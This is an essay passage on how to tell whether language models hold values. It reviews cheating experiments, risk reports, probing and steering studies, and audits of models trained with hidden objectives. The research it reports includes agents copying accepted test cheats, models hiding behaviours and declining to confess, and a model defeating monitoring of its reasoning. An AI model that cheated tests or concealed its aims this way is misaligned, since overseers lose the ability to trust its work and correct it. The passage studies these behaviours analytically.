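Someone who had seen only the score for agents working alone might have concluded that this model valued keeping to the rules. The higher figure doesn't rule this out. The model may care only about getting its work accepted, and have broken the rule once it saw that such work was accepted. It may care about following instructions but have taken the acceptance as a sign that the rule no longer applied, in which case only its beliefs changed. Or it may not have found a way to pass the test until it saw one.

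Vaid's other experiments count against the last of these as a full explanation. Of 68 lone agents who learned that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated with no example to copy. Approval clearly mattered too, since the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But agents could infer from that line both that cheating is risky and that the rule still applies, so the drop doesn't show whether the model was being prudent or had misunderstood its instructions. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by telling agents that the rule still applies but that nobody will enforce it.

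Even a test's ranking of models can depend on the circumstances. When the record contained no accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17 per cent. After a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 58 per cent. A dispositionalist can say that GPT-4.1 was always disposed to cheat once it saw others get away with it, and that the first test never triggered this disposition.

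Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is better evidence of a commitment to the rule than good behaviour when working alone, because the model had an example of cheating and didn't copy it. But the evidence comes from one kind of task, and Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

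A model may also behave well because it isn't able to do much harm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Some of its claims concern the models' aims, but the first, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", concerns what they can do and could be true whatever they valued. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and the *Risk Report* lists as a limitation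 that they may do so more often than Anthropic believes.

A shopkeeper who is bad at arithmetic may never manage to falsify his accounts, but we can't tell from his clean record what he would do if someone taught him how. Companies keep making their models more capable, so reassurance that depends on what the models can't do will weaken. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

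## Looking for values inside language models

Researchers who have a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a shopkeeper's brain while he counts out change. In principle, researchers could use these numbers to tell whether a model that keeps to a rule cares about the rule or only about getting its work accepted. But it is hard to know which of the numbers, if any, to count as values.

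### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the list then passes through many layers. Each layer updates it, and the final version determines how likely every possible next token is. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which control the calculations and stay fixed after training. The model also stores some results for each token in the KV cache and uses them when it processes later tokens.

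Many properties of a text seem to correspond to particular patterns of activations, which researchers call directions. To read a property, they train a probe, usually a formula such as

score = w·x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, then activations of (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. To change the property, researchers add some multiple of w to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. Adding w once turns (3, 1) into (5, 0), which scores 10. They then watch what the model does.

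A successful probe shows only a correlation. Suppose part of the prudent shopkeeper's brain registers noise. It would be most active when the shop is full, which is also when he is most careful to give the right change. A probe could therefore predict his honesty from that activity even if the activity had no influence on what he did. We could test for an influence by altering the activity and watching him serve the next customer.

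### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used both methods. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations at the end of a task's description. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's.

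To test whether the probe was only detecting the kinds of task that models tend to pick, Gilg and colleagues changed the models' preferences and kept the tasks the same. When a prompt said "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose. Across many such prompts, the correlation between changes in the scores and changes in the models' choices was about 0.95.

Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below harmless ones on average when Gemma had its usual helpful character, but 1.15 points above them when it played the evil one. They trained a second probe on a separate program that encodes what a text is about. It scored harmful answers lower in both cases, so the first probe was probably picking up more than the subject matter.

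Next they steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest negative steering to about 99 per cent with the strongest positive steering. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In Qwen, steering along the probe's direction didn't produce a similar change, although the probe had predicted Qwen's choices even better than Gemma's. Their steering method may not suit Qwen's design, but the result shows why accurate prediction isn't enough to establish a cause.

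Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that removing the direction left Gemma's natural choices essentially unchanged. So the direction can control what Gemma picks, but Gemma apparently doesn't need it to pick. Gilg and colleagues don't claim the direction is unique, and they found several unrelated directions that tracked the same preferences.

### Identical transcripts and different choices

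Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a model would act on an internal state that had left no trace in its words. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. They used short first-person passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones, and removed patterns that varied a lot in neutral text. This gave them a direction they could add to induce a "positive" state or subtract to induce a "negative" one.

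In the first experiment, each model "visited" two zones with meaningless names such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. Berg and Kaiser prompted the model six times for each zone, telling it that it was there and asking for a few sentences about its present experience. They steered the model during its visits to one zone but not the other. Then they turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

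However, steering also changed what the model wrote. Under negative steering, one model described a place full of flickering lights and crushing silence, so it may just have chosen the zone with the nicer description. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser removed this explanation as follows:

1. The model wrote all twelve descriptions without any steering.
2. It then processed the finished conversation again from the beginning, once for each strength of steering.
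3. Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it was processing the visits to one of the zones.
4. They turned the steering off and asked the same question as before.

Every word was the same each time. The only difference was in the KV cache, which held results that the model had computed under steering. They measured the model's preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

where p is the probability that the model would name that zone. In one session with the model OLMo-2-32B, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. The odds in favour of the steered zone therefore rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, or from 86 to 97 per cent. The model named the same zone in both cases, so its answer alone would not have revealed the difference.

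Over 160 sessions, OLMo's preference for the steered zone increased steadily as the steering became more positive, while steering in random directions had much smaller effects. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects of this kind in five of the seven models they tested. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed. This suggests that steering made the zone seem better or worse, rather than just making the model more likely to say its name. Steering with directions for "indoor", "large" and "fast" had smaller effects in the same five models.

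The experiment shows that a transcript can omit something that affects what the model does next. Anyone who equates a model's state with its recorded behaviour would have to say the model was in the same state in every run. A dispositionalist would not, because the runs differed in how likely the model was to choose each zone.

Berg and Kaiser created the hidden difference by interfering with the model, so it doesn't follow that transcripts never reveal a model's internal state. Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a model processes the same text twice without interference, its activations come out almost exactly the same. Someone could therefore reconstruct the model's state during an ordinary conversation from the transcript, but only if they also had the model and knew that nobody had tampered with it.

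### A bad place or a bad feeling

Berg and Kaiser also tried to find out what the hidden state was about. In some conversations, a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering the model during Maya's visits changed its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own preference.

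They conclude that steering mainly gave the zone a value that applied to anyone who might choose it. The model is more like someone who has heard that a room is awful than someone who remembers feeling awful in it. This is some evidence that the model evaluates the zones, but weak evidence that it felt anything in them.

In another experiment, OLMo's behaviour looks more like that of an animal escaping something unpleasant. OLMo could use a tool to remove an "adjustment" that nobody had explained to it. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering and 21 per cent under half that strength, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random directions. In one conversation it used the tool and denied having experiences in the same message. It did not give itself positive steering significantly more often than it used that tool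 when unsteered. However, OLMo wrote a short report on every turn, so it may have been reacting to its own words.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo from different stages of training. In the version that had only learned to predict text, the hidden state had almost no effect on choice. Most of the effect appeared after a stage that trained the model to favour answers that people or other judges prefer over ones they reject. But the valence direction was nearly identical in all the versions. The early model apparently represented pleasant and unpleasant things in a way that did little to guide its choices. A functionalist could say that it had a concept of pleasantness, and training turned this into something more like a preference.

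### Character traits

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for finding what they called persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses. Beckmann and Butlin say that one group comes from prompting a model to show a trait and the other from prompting it to suppress the trait. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A persona vector can be used to monitor a trait, or subtracted to weaken it.

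Persona vectors help to explain why training on a narrow task can change a model's whole character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they asked whom it would invite to dinner, it said Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on a single command can't have taught the model opinions about dinner guests, so it must have moved the model along a direction that already affected its behaviour on many subjects. The lookup-table robot at the till had no such direction, because each of its responses was a separate entry.

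It is still unclear whether the model wants to do harm or is only writing what an evil character would say. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that if there are minds here, they may belong to personas rather than to the model as a whole. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant and the evil character could then have different values even though the same weights produce both.

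The preference direction in Gemma fits this suggestion quite well. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the assistant's choices, but it also predicted the evil character's choices to some extent, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two characters' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. In open-ended conversation, steering in the positive direction made the evil character more evil.

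The direction therefore seems to track how much the current character prefers something, whatever that is. It can't stand for kindness or any other particular thing the assistant cares about. An engineer who strengthened it to make Gemma kinder might get the opposite if Gemma was playing a villain. Not all characters share the direction. In Qwen, a probe trained on the default assistant was useless for a version of the model that separate training had turned into a sadist.

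### Looking for what a model conceals

Developers especially want to find aims that a model hides. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced several techniques for auditing a model with a hidden objective. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because the model may reveal there what it has learned to conceal when answering as the assistant.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this technique and many others on 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country, and then trained it not to confess. Another language model, acting as the investigator, could question each model at length and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

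With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. It did best, at 58.0 per cent, with a tool that gave the model a wide variety of texts to continue, and reached 53.2 per cent with a similar tool for generating users' messages. Tools for reading or changing activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent.

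For now, asking a model many varied questions seems to reveal more than looking inside it. This may be due more to the tools and the investigator than to the models, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The test also concerned behaviour, and finding that a model flatters its users doesn't show what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve by doing so.

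Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is a simpler source of evidence about their motives. But this reasoning is text the model produces, not a direct record of its internal workings. A shopkeeper who was fined every time he talked about cheating would soon stop talking about it, whether or not he stopped cheating. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models not to confess, and the models then confessed far less often but still showed their hidden behaviours.

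Written reasoning can still be informative. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a passage in which Google's model Argon decides not to tamper with some software because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". This is a concern for reputation, like the prudent shopkeeper's reason for dealing fairly. A test that recorded only that Argon had left the software alone would not reveal it. But a model can write down one reason and act on another, and thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to.

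### When a cause of behaviour is a value

Williams reviews three studies that claim to have found something like emotions, pleasure or welfare inside language models. Each identified a state that varies in strength, can be positive or negative, and responds fairly predictably to events. Williams argues that this adds little by itself. We already knew that models often write emotionally and make consistent choices, so it is not very surprising that something inside them produces this behaviour.

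The state might be a goal or desire rather than a feeling. It might also be a judgement that something is good, or a belief about what some character feels. In one of the studies, Anthropic researchers found that a model represented its own supposed emotions in the same way as those of the user and of people in stories. Williams thinks these representations may be closer to believing that someone is afraid than to being afraid.

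Williams suggests several further tests for feelings. A bad feeling should motivate a model to change the feeling itself, just as pain motivates people to take painkillers, and should make the model interpret ambiguous situations more negatively. In the painkiller test, a model would choose between buttons that alter its internal state, without writing anything new between choices. OLMo's tool for removing steering is close to this test, except that OLMo wrote something every time.

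This argument is less of a problem for someone looking for values. If the state is a goal, it is a better candidate for a value than a passing feeling would be, unless valuing something requires feelings about it. However, the state might be only a judgement, like that of the reader who thinks the Icelandic sagas are valuable and has no interest in them. A state can also influence behaviour without being a value. The prudent shopkeeper's fear of exposure influences every sale he makes, but it isn't a concern for honesty.

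To count as a value, a state should at least help produce the model's ordinary choices by combining with the model's beliefs about the situation. Steering alone can't establish this, because it shows only what happens when someone forces the state to change. Researchers also need to remove the state and see what the model no longer does. On a role functionalist's view, two models could share a value even if it corresponded to different directions in each.

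Establishing what a state represents is harder. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active whenever a model refuses to lie. It might represent honesty or the risk of getting caught. They could separate the two by testing the model in situations where a lie would certainly go unnoticed and in others where the truth would get it into trouble. It is similarly unclear what Gemma's preference direction represents. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on choices between tasks, but it also gave clearly different scores to true and false statements, so it may register something broader than liking a task, such as whether the current character would approve of what it is reading.

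A value also has to last. The accountant values honesty even while she is asleep, but a model's activations exist only while it is processing text. If the model has values between conversations, they must be properties of its weights, such as a tendency to produce the same state whenever honesty is at stake. The state researchers find in the activations would then be one expression of that value. If a one-line instruction to play a villain reverses which choices the state promotes, the model as a whole doesn't have a stable value, though the assistant character might.

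### Whether activations are only more effects

A behaviourist can reply that these researchers have observed only effects, not values themselves. They have observed what a formula computes from a model's activations, or how the model behaves after someone alters those activations. The reply is as true here as it was of Putnam's V-waves, but a behaviourist who counts activations as effects no longer identifies values with behaviour.

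Gemma tends to choose a task if someone adds a certain vector to its activations, and the same vector works on many different tasks. This is easier to understand if the vector changes something that Gemma can use to compare the tasks. A more careful behaviourist might say that steering reveals only an unusual disposition, but that doesn't explain why the same vector works across tasks, and we can't describe the disposition without mentioning Gemma's internal states.

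Researchers also treat their measurements as evidence of something beyond the measurements themselves. Steering suggests that the preference direction strongly influences Gemma's choices, while removing it suggests that it influences them only slightly. Williams infers that Gilg and colleagues have found at most part of the model's decision-making mechanism. If a preference were nothing more than the results of such tests, there would be no reason to look for the rest of the mechanism.
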